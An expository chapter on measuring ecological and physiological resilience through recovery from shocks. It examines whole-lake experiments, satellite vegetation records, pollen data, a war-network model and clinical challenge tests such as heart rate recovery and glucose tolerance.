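In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues describe how they changed the top of Peter Lake's food web by adding largemouth bass. In early 2008 the lake held about 39 adult bass and was full of small plankton-eating fish, such as sunfish and minnows. They added 12 adult bass in July 2008, 15 in June 2009 and another 15 that July. The bass bred in 2009, and by late August the lake had about 1,280 young bass.

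Bass eat small fish and frighten the rest into the shallows. With fewer small fish feeding in the open water, larger water fleas survive there and eat more algae. The researchers expected the water fleas and algae to rise and fall in cycles for a while as a result. The change can sustain itself because small fish compete with young bass and sometimes eat them, so more bass grow up as the small fish decline. By mid-August 2010, Peter Lake resembled Paul Lake, where bass already dominated, in its numbers of small fish, its zooplankton and its chlorophyll, the pigment ecologists use to estimate the amount of algae.

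Bass are a driver only if their numbers are set from outside the lake, and after 2009 most of the new bass had hatched in the lake. In a model that treats bass as a state variable, the additions would be pulses, and together they were large enough that the lake didn't return to its earlier state.

Every day for three summers, the team trapped small fish, netted zooplankton and measured chlorophyll in both lakes, while floating sensors recorded chlorophyll every five minutes. They calculated each day's indicators from the previous 28 days. To estimate one indicator, the "return rate", they fitted a straight line to each day's chlorophyll plotted against the previous day's and subtracted the slope from 1. If the slope is 0.9, a deviation shrinks by 10% in a day, so the return rate is 0.1. This rate is another form of the lag-1 autocorrelation, and the team did not measure it by disturbing the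 chlorophyll and timing its return. With only 28 readings, a return rate of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.08.

In Peter Lake, the earliest warning sign came in late summer 2008, when slow fluctuations in the sensor readings began to grow relative to fast ones. Variance was high for most of 2009 and in early 2010. The return rate was close to zero for most of July 2009 and again in 2010 until late July. None of these warning signs appeared in Paul Lake. In the three summers before the experiment, Peter's chlorophyll had varied less than Paul's, relative to the average, so the difference was not simply due to Peter being a more variable lake.

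Ryan Batt analysed the sensor records and found that the first warning in some variables came more than a year before the shift. Batt also tried many ways of calculating the lake's metabolism, but told the University of Wisconsin–Madison, in *Scientists find early warning indicators of major ecological change*, that "the simplest measurements were better".

The first near-zero return rates appeared about 13 months before the two lakes looked alike. That is the lead time before the end of the change, not before a tipping point, which the researchers didn't locate. Carpenter and colleagues describe the warnings as visible while the transition was under way. By July 2009 they had already added 27 bass, and the food web was reorganising. Someone deciding whether it is safe to add any bass would need an earlier signal.

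The low return rate may not mean that recovery was slow. Chlorophyll in Peter Lake swung strongly in 2009 and the first half of 2010, as the researchers had expected. A smooth cycle that repeats every 30 days has a day-to-day autocorrelation of 0.98, which gives an apparent return rate of 0.02 however quickly the lake recovers from a shock. A separate test found nonlinear behaviour in Peter's chlorophyll but not in Paul's, which fits a food-web transition but doesn't show how fast the lake was recovering. Adding or removing algae and timing the return would have been a more direct check.

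### Stopping the nutrients in time

The bass experiment left open whether a warning comes early enough to act on. *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (2017) describes a test of this in Peter Lake in 2015. A team led by Michael Pace, an environmental scientist at the University of Virginia, added nitrogen and phosphorus to the surface water every day from 1 June until the indicators passed limits the team had set in advance, which happened on 29 June. By then the team had added about 2.3 kilograms of phosphorus, at a daily dose of 3 milligrams per square metre, or about 80 grams for the whole lake.

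Algal pigments, dissolved oxygen and pH then fell rapidly in Peter Lake, and it came to resemble the unfertilised lake. A third lake, which the researchers kept fertilising, had a large bloom of cyanobacteria. Pace says in the University of Virginia's *Scientists Develop Early-Warning System for Toxic Algae Blooms* that the system gave its first warnings more than two weeks before the bloom.

This is good evidence that the warnings came early enough for stopping to work, but weaker evidence that the indicators identified the right moment to stop. Algae that depend on added nutrients tend to decline when the supply ends, so stopping a week earlier or later might have worked just as well. The third lake also differed from Peter, so an earlier experiment on Peter itself is a better guide to what would have happened there if fertilisation had continued. *Whole-ecosystem test of early warnings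 for cyanobacteria blooms* (Carpenter, Batt and colleagues, 2015) reports that Peter bloomed after 70 days when it was fertilised at the same daily rate without stopping.

How easily a bloom can be reversed also depends on the kind of threshold. Batt and colleagues describe two ways nutrients can tip a lake. In a deep lake, phosphorus builds up in the mud and can later escape into the water, producing a fold. In their model, the clear-water equilibrium vanishes when the phosphorus input exceeds about 1.00 gram per square metre per year, and the lake isn't sure to become clear again until the input drops below about 0.52. A bloom like Peter Lake's is closer to a Hopf bifurcation, in which algae and the animals that graze on them begin to oscillate. Peter's quick recovery therefore doesn't show that a manager could reverse a fold after a similar warning.

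In another whole-lake experiment, with replicate lakes, ecologists reversed a disturbance, but the lakes ended up with a different amount of algae and a different mix of zooplankton species than they had at the start. Pace's team considers it safer to keep excess nutrients out of lakes than to rely on stopping the inputs in time.

### Six enrichments

The 2015 experiment was part of a larger series. Wilkinson, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes*, analysed six whole-lake nutrient additions, counting each lake in each summer separately. Blooms followed five of the six additions. In all but one case, at least one indicator gave a warning before chlorophyll peaked, and larger blooms had more warnings. The indicators also ranked the lakes correctly by resilience.

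The warnings came 1 to 61 days before a bloom. Even one day is enough time to close a beach, and two months is enough to reduce the nutrient supply. Counting a success whenever at least one indicator responds is a lenient standard. If six independent indicators each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 26%.

In Tuesday Lake, whose water is stained brown, whether the indicators gave a false alarm depended on the rule for combining them. Carpenter and Batt's team fertilised the lake at the same rate as Peter Lake in the earlier experiment. Chlorophyll increased, but there was no bloom of cyanobacteria. The team counted a warning when an indicator rose more than two standard deviations above its level in Paul Lake. Autocorrelation passed this limit about 14 days after fertilisation began, but the standard deviation didn't pass it until day 80. Carpenter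 and colleagues count this as a correct forecast of no bloom because they interpret the two indicators together. Autocorrelation alone would have given a false alarm. In Peter Lake, both indicators rose more than 55 days before the bloom.

A later comparison of alarm rates, published in 2022, was less favourable to autocorrelation. Alarms based on the standard deviation were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent when a lake was being pushed towards a bloom as when it wasn't. Alarms based on autocorrelation were much rarer, and they were no more frequent before a bloom than at other times for any variable. This matters for the theory because autocorrelation is more closely tied to the recovery rate than the standard deviation is.

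Researchers can measure many places in a lake at once instead of waiting for a long record. Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017), in *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, found that the differences between places within a fertilised lake changed before a bloom in the way theory predicts, and saw no such change in an unfertilised lake. But in a later enrichment experiment that compared the two approaches, indicators based on time did better than the spatial statistics, which fluctuated from one sampling date to the next and overlapped heavily with those of the reference lake.

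All these experiments used only one or two lakes per treatment, so any difference between Peter and Paul Lakes could come from something peculiar to Peter. Pace, Carpenter and Wilkinson (2019), in *Long-term studies and reproducibility*, partly address this limitation. Researchers have added nitrogen and phosphorus to Peter Lake in nine different years, with reproducible results, so a single year's weather is unlikely to explain the response. But the repeated experiments don't show whether other lakes would respond the same way.

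The researchers also knew in advance which lake would change, what would change it and roughly when, and they had a model of the food web and decades of experience with these lakes. In the bass experiment, they focused on chlorophyll because it responds strongly to changes in the food web and sensors can measure it often. They tried windows of 14 to 42 days before settling on 28, but the overall patterns were similar for any window longer than 21 days. Batt and colleagues likewise found that the rise in autocorrelation in 2015 didn't depend on whether they used frequent readings or combined them over longer intervals. So these settings probably don't explain the results, but the choice of lake and variable might.

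Managers of most lakes have neither a reference lake nor a planned change in a driver. In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) applied the indicators to long-term plankton records from nine lakes around the world. Most indicators did no better than chance, and few of the abrupt changes looked like true tipping points.

### Timing the return from a nutrient pulse

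Some ecologists have added a single dose of nutrients to a lake and timed how long the water took to return to normal. In one experiment, published in 2000, researchers gave nutrient pulses to two small lakes with different food webs. Algae increased more readily in the lake with zooplankton-eating fish, because fewer zooplankton were left to graze on the algae, but that lake also recovered faster. Two lakes can therefore rank in opposite orders on resistance and recovery speed.

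*Food web complexity alters phytoplankton persistence and resilience to nutrient pulses* (2026) describes the closest thing to a repeated recovery test, an experiment in six artificial ponds in Iowa, each covering about 400 square metres. The researchers set up three food webs in two ponds each. The simplest had bluegill and yellow perch, the intermediate one also had largemouth bass, and the most complex had bass and fathead minnows as well. In summer 2020, the researchers added two pulses of nitrogen and phosphorus, five weeks apart, to one pond of each pair to imitate storm runoff, and kept the other as a reference. The pulses raised nutrient concentrations by about 3% and then 5%.

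The researchers counted the days until chlorophyll deviated significantly from reference conditions, and then the days until it returned:

| Food web | Days to respond, first pulse | Days to respond, second pulse | Days to recover, first pulse | Days to recover, second pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 24 | 8 | 5 | 22 |
| Intermediate | 18 | 24 | 23 | not finished |
| Complex | no response | no response | – | – |

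The experiment ended less than a week after the second response began in the intermediate pond, when chlorophyll there was apparently returning to normal. The simple pond responded three times as fast to the second pulse as to the first and took more than four times as long to recover, as the theory predicts for a system losing resilience.

Several other explanations are possible, though. The second pulse was larger, and the first may have weakened the pond, as the repeated shocks may have done in the containers of lake water. A violent windstorm mixed all the ponds 12 days after the second pulse, just after chlorophyll in the simple pond had begun to deviate. The same pond turned out to contain ten bigmouth buffalo, large plankton-eating fish left over from an experiment the year before. With only one pulsed pond per food web, nobody can separate these influences.

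The recovery times in the table also differ from the return time 1/λ, because they run from one statistical threshold to another and so depend on how high the chlorophyll rose in between. If the return is exponential, doubling the height of the peak adds about 70% of a return time even when λ hasn't changed. Fitting a curve to the decline after the peak would avoid this problem.

A statistical model also gave evidence of a critical transition in the simple pond after the first pulse. But chlorophyll was back to normal five days after it first deviated, so the pond can't have settled into a lasting alternative state at that point.

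The complex pond did not respond, which suggests high resistance but gives no recovery rate to compare with later tests. A larger dose might have produced one. Adding nutrients also disturbs algae indirectly. In the other two ponds, chlorophyll took 8 to 24 days to respond, long enough for the weather to interfere. Removing some of the algae would change chlorophyll at once, but this is much harder in a pond than in a laboratory culture.

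Water that recovers faster isn't always safer. In an experiment that compared different levels of nutrient addition, a disturbance reduced dissolved oxygen in both the upper and lower layers of the water. Oxygen fell furthest at the highest nutrient level, but it typically returned soonest there and latest where the researchers had added no nutrients. Judging resilience by recovery speed would therefore have made the most heavily fertilised water look the healthiest. One possible reason for the faster recovery is that algae with more nutrients produce oxygen faster.

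## Recovery after droughts, fires and other natural shocks

Droughts, fires and storms disturb ecosystems too large to experiment on. If a record covers the years before and after such a shock, researchers can use it to measure recovery. They look for an abrupt drop in the state variable, estimate the variable's normal level from the rest of the record, and fit an exponential curve to its return to that level. The rate of that curve estimates λ, which researchers can compare between places, or between an earlier and a later shock in the same place. This method can cover whole continents, unlike clearing plots by hand, but researchers can't control the size, kind or timing of the shock.

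### Satellite records of vegetation

A 2022 analysis applied the method to natural vegetation worldwide. It mainly used satellite readings of *vegetation optical depth*, a microwave measurement that rises with the amount of leaf and wood. The readings covered 1992 to 2017, in cells about 25 kilometres across. The analysis also used NDVI, a greenness index calculated from reflected light.

The researchers removed the seasonal cycle and any slow trend from each cell's record. They then slid a nine-month window along it and compared the average of the window's first half with that of its second. They treated the steepest 1% of changes as possible shocks and kept only those where the raw reading had dropped by more than 0.01 and the five years after the shock resembled the five years before. For each remaining shock, they fitted an exponential curve to the five years after the lowest point.

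One cell in the Brazilian Amazon had large drops in 2007 and 2010. The two fitted curves gave recovery rates of 0.34 and 0.41 per half-month, or return times of about six and five weeks. Trees can't regrow that fast, so the curves presumably track the return of leaves and water. The curves explained only 32% and 44% of the variation. One possible reason is that the five years after the first drop include the second.

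The analysis mainly tested whether passive indicators give the same recovery rates as real shocks. The researchers calculated autocorrelation and variance from the five years before each shock and compared them with the recovery after it. They had reasonably good recovery curves for 11,538 shocks at 10,620 places. Typical values of both indicators varied with the recovery rate λ much as theory predicts, and the match improved when they kept only the best-fitting recoveries. Recovery rates estimated from autocorrelation and from variance tended to err in opposite directions.

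The match was much weaker for NDVI. Grass can quickly make a burnt forest look green again, while optical depth stays low until the leaves and stems have grown back.

The agreement for optical depth is the best evidence so far that passive indicators carry information about recovery outside the laboratory. But it holds for medians over thousands of places, with wide scatter around them, so it is weak evidence about any single forest. For the variance comparison, the researchers also had to estimate how strong the background shocks were, and they used the measured recovery rate to do so.

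Some of the agreement may be automatic. Every record has a steepest 1% of changes, even if nothing unusual happened there. *Global vegetation resilience linked to water availability and variability* identifies shocks the same way and states that some are false positives. If a "shock" is only a large ordinary fluctuation, its decay and the autocorrelation describe the same process, so they are bound to agree.

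Most places had only one large shock in 25 years, so the researchers couldn't use recoveries to see whether resilience was changing and used the passive indicators instead. Among places with a significant trend in at least one indicator, the share losing resilience rose from 28% in 1992–2004 to 59% in 2004–2017. The recoveries support this result only indirectly, because the researchers used them to test the indicators across different places, not within one place over time.

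### When the satellite estimates are reliable

In *Reliability of vegetation resilience estimates depends on biomass density*, Smith and Boers (2023), two members of the same team, looked for a way to check the passive estimates where no shock had occurred. They calculated λ once from autocorrelation and once from variance, using five vegetation indices from a single satellite instrument, and treated a large difference between the two values as a sign that neither was reliable. The values agreed best in open vegetation such as shrubland and grassland, and worst in dense tropical and far northern forests. In parts of the tropics the autocorrelation was negative, which gives no recovery rate. Where the two estimates were within a factor of two, more places had lost resilience than gained it between 2000 and 2022.

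This check turned out to be weaker than it looked. Liu, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators*, proved that the two estimates agree almost by construction. Let V be the variance of a record and a its autocorrelation. A straight line that predicts each reading from the one before leaves an unexplained variance s² of about (1 − a²)V. The variance-based estimate is then

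λ = −½ ln(1 − s²/V) ≈ −½ ln(a²) = −ln a

for positive a, which is the autocorrelation-based estimate. This holds for any long record without gaps, including a list of random numbers. In shorter records, the remaining difference depends mostly on how unusual the first reading happens to be.

Gaps in the record break the link between autocorrelation and variance, because one missing reading removes two pairs of neighbours from the autocorrelation but only one value from the variance. Clouds hide rainforests more often than grassland, so they may cause part of the disagreement that Smith and Boers found in dense forests. Liu and colleagues also found that outliers lower the autocorrelation, which makes vegetation look more resilient than it is. Fitted recoveries from real shocks are useful even if they are rare, because they come from a different stretch of the record than the two indicators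 and so have no built-in agreement with them.

The newest method, in *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems*, avoids removing the seasons beforehand. It estimates the recovery rate and the moving baseline together, from the regression

(change in x) / (time between readings) = −λx + m(t) + noise

where m(t) combines yearly waves with a straight-line trend. Gaps and uneven spacing do little harm, because each change is divided by the time it took. For a greenness index, λ was slightly lower worldwide in 2013–2025 than in 2001–2012. The result neither confirms nor refutes earlier reports that the Amazon is losing resilience, because greenness stops responding once a forest is dense enough.

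*Spatial correlation increase in single-sensor satellite data reveals loss of Amazon rainforest* (2023) uses optical depth from one sensor at a time, which rules out false trends from merging satellites, and reports that the forest lost resilience. *Physiological fidelity of a satellite-derived forest resilience indicator in the Amazon* (2026) compares autocorrelation with field measurements of the trees' safety margin, meaning how much drought their water-carrying system can take. Forests with a larger safety margin had lower autocorrelation, and the margin explained up to 57% of the variation. The strength of this relationship depended on the vegetation index, how often the satellite took readings and the length of the time window used to calculate autocorrelation.

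### Tropical forests over 20,000 years

Satellite records are too short to show a forest growing back. Lake and bog sediments preserve pollen for thousands of years, and the share that comes from forest plants is a rough measure of forest cover. Cole, Bhagwat and Willis (2014), in *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance*, collected 71 pollen records from the tropics and found 283 occasions in the past 20,000 years when forest pollen dropped sharply and then rose. Their recovery rate is

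100 × (F_max − F_min) / (F_pre − F_min) / T

where F_pre is the share of forest pollen before the drop, F_min the lowest point, F_max the highest point of the recovery and T the years between the last two. If forest pollen drops from 80% to 40% and climbs back to 70% in 150 years, the forest has made up three-quarters of its loss, at 0.5% a year.

Forests recovered at a median rate of about 0.46% a year. At that rate, a forest takes 210 years to reach 95.5% recovery, the median level at which regrowth stopped. Projected recovery times ranged from under 10 years to 6,846, with a median of 141 years in Central America and 415 in Asia. Forests recovered at 2.84% a year after hurricanes, landslides and similar events, but at 0.41% after climatic changes or human clearing. With only 13 events in the hurricane and landslide group, the difference between its rate and the rate after climatic changes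 wasn't statistically significant.

The strongest pattern was that forests with more frequent disturbances recovered faster. In the fitted model, doubling the frequency was associated with an 88% higher recovery rate. Cole and colleagues attribute this to adaptation and note that it contrasts with studies in which recovery slows as disturbance increases.

The method of calculating the rate could produce part of this pattern. Suppose two forests both return exponentially at 1% of the remaining loss per year. One is disturbed again after 50 years, when it has made up 39% of its loss, an average of 0.79% a year. The other has 200 years and makes up 86%, an average of 0.43% a year. The frequently disturbed forest seems to recover almost twice as fast, although λ is the same. Frequent disturbance may speed recovery, but fast recovery may also raise the count of disturbances, because a forest that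 recovers quickly can leave more separate drops in the sediment.

### Disputes between states before the First World War

Political scientists have tried the same reasoning on wars. Morrison, Kutz and Gabbay (2022), in *Transitions between peace and systemic war as bifurcations in a signed network*, model relations between states as a network of ties, where X_ij is positive if states i and j cooperate and negative if they are in conflict:

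dX_ij/dt = −β(X_ij − D_ij) + L tanh((1/γ) Σ_k X_ik X_kj)

The first term pulls each pair of states back to its usual relationship, D_ij, with strength β. The second pushes states that share allies or enemies toward friendship and other pairs toward hostility, with a maximum strength L. As states become more sensitive to each other's alliances (a higher 1/γ), the peaceful equilibrium disappears at a fold and the network splits into two hostile camps. Peace returns only when the sensitivity drops to a value lower than the one at which the network split.

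In simulations, Morrison and colleagues disturbed the peaceful network and measured how fast it recovered. The recovery rate was about 0.2√d, where d is the distance to the threshold, as theory predicts for a fold. They brought the network closer to the threshold by making the disturbances larger, so a slow recovery could result from a large disturbance as well as from a fragile peace.

Morrison and colleagues then applied the idea to Britain, France, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia in the four decades before 1914. They treated long-lasting alliances and rivalries as the equilibrium, and militarised disputes, which flare up and fade quickly, as the shocks. The recovery rates varied widely and didn't consistently fall as the war approached, so they gave no consistent estimate of the distance to war. They suggest that data on all the European states would allow a fuller test.

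Even a steady decline would have depended heavily on the model. The historical data supply the dates and participants of disputes, but the fold, the square-root law and the scores that turn alliances and disputes into tie values are assumptions or results of the model, and the factor of 0.2 comes from simulation. Because d, the estimated distance to war, is proportional to the square of the recovery rate, a rate 20% too high makes d 44% too large. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a review of this field, describes the jump from peace to war as a modelling analogy, not a measured critical point.

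### Which biases a planned shock removes

Natural shocks vary widely in size, and large ones make recovery look slow. In the grazing model at a pressure of 2.5, timing the return from a 25% loss gives a rate of 0.10, about half the true λ. If droughts get worse, the measured rate will drop even if the pasture's resilience stays the same. An experimenter can avoid this by using the same small pulse every time. Comparing recovery times instead of rates makes the problem worse, because recovery time also depends on how well the system resisted the shock, as *Biodiversity resilience in a tropical rainforest* (2026) explains.

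The kind of shock also matters. A drought is both a pulse and a press because it removes leaves and also keeps the soil dry while the plants recover. The 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in China set off tens of thousands of landslides that left bare slopes and severe erosion. *Unraveling Spatiotemporal Heterogeneity and Driving Mechanism of Vegetation Recovery* (2026) notes that vegetation on such ground typically doesn't recover along a simple, steady curve, so a single λ describes it poorly. A planned test can change the state variable without changing the driver, though not every test does. In the tanks of lake water, for example, the experimenters added phosphate just after each pulse.

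Places that never recover tend to be left out of the data. The satellite analysis kept only vegetation that returned to its earlier state, and Cole and colleagues selected records that showed both a disturbance and a recovery. Suppose half of 100 forests recover at a rate of 0.4 and half at 0.1, an average of 0.25. If a severe drought permanently destroys 30 of the slow ones, the average among the remaining forests rises to 0.31, and the region looks more resilient after losing nearly a third of its forests. *Three-and-a-half million years of Tibetan Plateau vegetation dynamics* (2025) partly avoids this by recording vegetation types that never came back as "not recovering". In a planned test, the experimenter knows everything that received a shock, so the failures are easy to count.

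Planning helps less when shocks overlap. An experimenter can wait for a quiet period before starting, but can't stop a storm from arriving halfway through, as one did in the Iowa ponds. Running the test on several replicates at different times reduces the chance that one storm will spoil them all.

A drifting baseline remains a problem even if the experimenter chooses the shock. If a system with a λ of 0.2 per month loses 10 units just as its equilibrium drops by 2, it will still be 4.9 units below its old level after five months, and measuring recovery towards that level would give a rate of 0.14. An undisturbed control solves this if it drifts in the same way, because the difference between the two systems still decays at 0.2. The intact tussocks were the control in the tidal marshes. Natural shocks rarely leave one, since a drought that reaches one forest usually reaches its neighbours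 too.

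## Challenge tests in human physiology

Doctors routinely apply small, planned stresses to see how well a patient recovers. In a *challenge test*, the patient receives a standard load, such as a session on a treadmill or a sugary drink, and the doctor measures how heart rate, blood sugar, or another state variable changes and then returns to baseline. To learn whether a slow return predicts illness or death, researchers test a large group of people and follow them for years.

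Challenge tests apply a load because people who respond to it very differently can look alike at rest. *Using the Stressor-System-Resilience Resources-Outcomes (SSRO) scaffold*, a 2026 framework for resilience research in medicine, distinguishes structural indicators such as muscle mass, which a doctor can measure at any time, from dynamic ones that appear only under challenge. In one group of older people, for example, heart rate 30 to 60 seconds after standing up predicted death, but heart rate before standing did not.

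These follow-up studies have an advantage over ecological research because ecologists can rarely follow enough lakes or forests to count how many collapse. But most of them test each person once and compare different people, whereas the yeast experiments tracked one kind of population as a driver changed. A person may recover slowly without being close to collapse, like the slow pasture in the grazing model.

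### Heart rate after exercise

The vagus nerve slows the heart. Its activity drops during exercise and returns when exercise stops, which brings the heart rate down quickly. Low vagal activity was already a known risk factor for death. In *Heart-rate recovery immediately after exercise as a predictor of mortality* (1999), Cole, Blackstone and colleagues tested whether a slow fall in heart rate after exercise also predicts death. They followed 2,428 adults, average age 57, for six years after an exercise test. They counted recovery as abnormal if the heart rate fell by 12 beats per minute or less in the first minute after peak exercise.

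The 639 people with abnormal recovery had four times the others' risk of death. Their risk was still twice as high after adjustment for age, sex, workload, signs of heart disease and other factors (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.7).

Heart rate recovery predicts death well for a one-minute measurement, but it is a poor guide to any one patient's outcome. According to the review *Heart Rate Recovery Assessed by Cardiopulmonary Exercise Testing* (2023), the test identified 56% of the 213 people who died within six years. That means about 119 of the 639 people with slow recovery died, or 19%, compared with about 5% of the rest.

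Other studies found similar differences. The review describes one of over 7,000 patients, in which 17% of those with slow recovery died over an average of 3.7 years, compared with 9% of the others. *Heart Rate Recovery After Stress Testing Predicts Mortality Risk* (Sadovsky, 2000) reports on a test with lighter exercise in 5,234 adults without heart disease. The largest recent analysis, *Markers of Autonomic Function and Cancer Mortality Risk in Healthy Adults* (2026), covers 75,308 people. The risk of dying from cancer was 9% higher for every 10 beats less that heart rate had recovered after five minutes, or 6% higher after adjustment for fitness.

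The number of beats by which the heart slows, though, depends on how far it sped up during exercise as well as on its recovery rate. Suppose two people have a resting heart rate of 70 and the same recovery rate, λ, of 0.3 per minute. One reaches 170 during exercise and slows by 26 beats in the first minute. The other reaches only 110 and slows by 10 beats, which counts as abnormal. Cole, Blackstone and colleagues partly dealt with this by adjusting for resting heart rate and the rise during exercise.

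The first minute of recovery may also be the wrong period for estimating distance to a tipping point. *Association of heart rate recovery with mortality risk* (2026) explains that the vagus nerve acts rapidly, while sympathetic activity, which speeds up the heart, declines gradually. A one-minute test therefore mostly measures the fast component of recovery, but the slowest component is the one whose rate reaches zero at a tipping point.

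### Blood pressure after standing

Standing up is an even milder challenge, which adults typically face 50 to 60 times a day. Blood pressure drops within 10 to 20 seconds and has nearly recovered by 40 seconds on average, according to *Functional Analysis of Continuous, High-Resolution Measures in Aging Research*. A finger sensor can track the recovery beat by beat.

In 2014, Lagro and colleagues reported that poor recovery of systolic pressure, the peak pressure during each heartbeat, predicted death among older patients at a falls clinic. *Preoperative physical resilience indicators and their associations with postoperative outcomes* (Klop, Melis and colleagues, 2025) cites this result and evidence linking poor recovery to faster cognitive decline in people with Alzheimer's disease. *Impaired orthostatic blood pressure recovery is associated with unexplained and injurious falls* (Finucane,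 O'Connell and colleagues, 2017) linked poor recovery to falls. Among older people living at home, those whose pressure had not recovered after 60 seconds had 4.7 times the odds of a hip fracture, although the confidence interval ran from 2.1 to 10.3.

The evidence on falls is mixed. *Beat-to-Beat Blood Pressure Monitoring and Orthostatic Hypotension-Related Falls in Two Cohorts* (2025) reports on two small groups. In the first, people who had fallen before the test did not regain their earlier blood pressure within three minutes of standing up from lying down, while those who hadn't fallen recovered quickly. In the second, the researchers recorded falls after the test and found no association with blood pressure. This group stood up from a chair, which is a weaker challenge. But only the second group could show whether the test predicts falls, because a fall can itself leave someone less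 active and in worse condition. In October 2026, Arbieto Alvarez, Hertneck and colleagues still described the literature as controversial in *Orthostatic blood pressure fluctuations and risk of falls in community-dwelling older adults*.

Slow recovery may also have a cause largely unrelated to the stability of blood pressure control. Leg muscles help to squeeze blood back to the heart, and *Relationship between sarcopenia and orthostatic blood pressure recovery* (Duggan, Knight and Romero-Ortuno, 2023) reports slower recovery between 10 and 20 seconds in people with sarcopenia, the loss of muscle with age. In another study, people whose pressure dropped faster were more likely to be frail and to have fallen, but the sensitivity of the reflex that restores pressure was not related to frailty or falls. The same test may have given those people a larger shock.

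### Frailty and the glucose test

*Frailty* is a reduced ability to cope with stressors, in which a minor illness or injury can lead to serious decline. According to *Rerouting Geriatric Medicine by Complementing Static Frailty Measures With Dynamic Resilience Indicators* (Olde Rikkert and Melis, 2019), 16% of Europeans over 80 are frail. Some doctors measure frailty with an index that adds up a patient's diseases, disabilities and abnormal laboratory results. Others use the Fried criteria, which include weak grip and slow walking. Olde Rikkert and Melis count more than 50 such measures, all of which assess the patient at a single time, so none tracks the response to stress that defines frailty.

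Researchers at Johns Hopkins University, including Ravi Varadhan and Jeremy Walston, have tried to measure the response directly. Schumock, Bandeen-Roche and colleagues (2024), in *Nonlinear modeling of oral glucose tolerance test response*, summarise three earlier studies of older women:

- Frail women without diabetes had about the same blood glucose as other women before a sugary drink, but higher glucose two hours after it.
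- After an injection of ACTH, which stimulates the adrenal glands, levels of the hormone DHEA rose faster in frailer women. Average levels before and after the injection did not differ significantly.
- After a 30-second contraction of a shin muscle, frail women took longer to rebuild phosphocreatine, an energy store in the muscle.

These comparisons show that frail people respond differently, but not that a different response comes before frailty. The hormone result is also about how fast the hormone rises, so it isn't evidence of slow recovery.

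Schumock and colleagues then looked for a link between glucose recovery and later health in 1,120 adults over 50. Each person drank 75 grams of glucose and gave seven blood samples over two hours. The researchers fitted the samples to a model in which glucose overshoots and swings back:

Y(t) = Y_F + Ae^(−kt) sin(ωt)

Y_F is the fasting level, A sets the size of the swings, and ω sets their frequency. The swings shrink at the rate k, so k is the recovery rate λ. None of the model's summary measures was related to walking speed or survival.

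One of those summaries was the "effective period", 2π/√(ω² + k²), which the model's inventors had used to tell people with diabetes from people without it. It is a poor measure of recovery rate because it mixes k with ω. With k = 0.5 and ω = 1.5 per hour, the effective period is 4.0 hours and the return time, 1/k, is 2 hours. Swapping the two values leaves the effective period at 4.0 hours but cuts the return time to 40 minutes.

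The model also failed to fit 36% of the curves adequately, which may partly explain the null result. A purely statistical description of the curves' shapes did better, with one component related to both faster walking and longer survival. Glucose responses therefore carry information about health, but this study gives no evidence that the recovery rate does.

### Keeping the load safe and standard

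Doctors protect patients partly by choosing who takes a test and when it stops. A symptom-limited exercise test ends when symptoms prevent the patient from continuing. The Baltimore ageing study that supplied the glucose data doesn't give the glucose drink to people who take insulin for diabetes. Klop and colleagues left out patients who physically couldn't do the standing or grip tests. These precautions make the data less complete, because the people they exclude are often those likely to recover worst. Equipment can have the same effect. About a quarter of the blood-pressure measurements in Klop and colleagues' older group were missing, partly because finger sensors work badly on stiff blood vessels and cold or arthritic fingers.

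Standard procedures make the results comparable. Participants fast for at least ten hours before the glucose test and may not eat, smoke or exercise during it. Klop and colleagues had patients rest for five minutes before the standing test and used their average blood pressure from 60 to 30 seconds before standing as the baseline.

Small differences in procedure can change which results count as abnormal. Many early exercise tests measured heart rate while patients cooled down with light exercise, so Watanabe, Thamilarasan and colleagues (2001) tested 5,438 people without a cool-down in *Heart Rate Recovery Immediately After Treadmill Exercise and Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*. The heart slows more when a person stops completely, so the limit has to be higher. *Clinical Usefulness of Response Profiles to Rapidly Incremental Cardiopulmonary Exercise Testing* lists these limits for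 predicting death:

| Patients | Exercise | Slow recovery in the first minute (beats per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Referred for exercise testing | Treadmill, cool-down | 12 or less |
| Referred for exercise testing | Treadmill, no cool-down | 18 or less |
| Chronic heart failure | Treadmill, cool-down | Less than 6.5 |
| Chronic heart failure | Treadmill, no cool-down | 12 or less |
| Chronic heart failure | Bicycle, cool-down | Less than 17 |
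| Chronic obstructive lung disease | Bicycle, cool-down | 14 or less |

A fall of 15 beats can therefore be normal or abnormal, depending on the machine, the cool-down and the patient's illness. Researchers chose these limits because they separated people with higher and lower death rates, so the limits aren't estimates of a tipping point.

The same load can also perturb people by different amounts. A 75-gram glucose drink provides 1.5 grams per kilogram of body weight for a 50-kilogram person, and half that for a 100-kilogram person. Exercise tests avoid this problem by taking each person close to their own limit, but the result then depends on how hard the person is willing to try. A true recovery rate would be the same for any small load, whereas the glucose level two hours after the drink depends on the dose.

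Medicine has no comparable standard test for resilience as a whole. *From frailty to resilience* (2025) notes that glucose and ACTH tests give some insight into the body's reserves but cover only part of them.

### Slow recovery as a general warning sign

Some researchers think slow recovery is a sign of vulnerability throughout the body. In *Slowing Down of Recovery as Generic Risk Marker for Acute Severity Transitions* (2016), Olde Rikkert, Dakos and colleagues proposed that critical slowing down could help predict attacks of asthma, migraine, epilepsy, depression and irregular heartbeat. They presented this as a hypothesis, with supporting examples from blood pressure, heart rate, mood and breathing. In *Quantifying resilience of humans and other animals* (2018), Scheffer, Bolhuis and colleagues suggested estimating resilience without a deliberate challenge, using the many tiny recoveries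 in data from wearable sensors.

Olde Rikkert and Melis explain the idea with a fold model, in which an older patient near the tipping point may seem well until a small stressor causes delirium, fainting or a fall. As evidence for a single underlying resilience, they cite an experiment that exposed 100,000 nematode worms to stressors such as heat and chemicals. The survival curves had a similar shape whatever the stressor. This suggests that something common to the whole organism affects when worms die, but the curves don't show how fast worms recover from small shocks. Olde Rikkert and Melis acknowledge that it isn't obvious that one property determines the risk of conditions as different as delirium, depression and falls.

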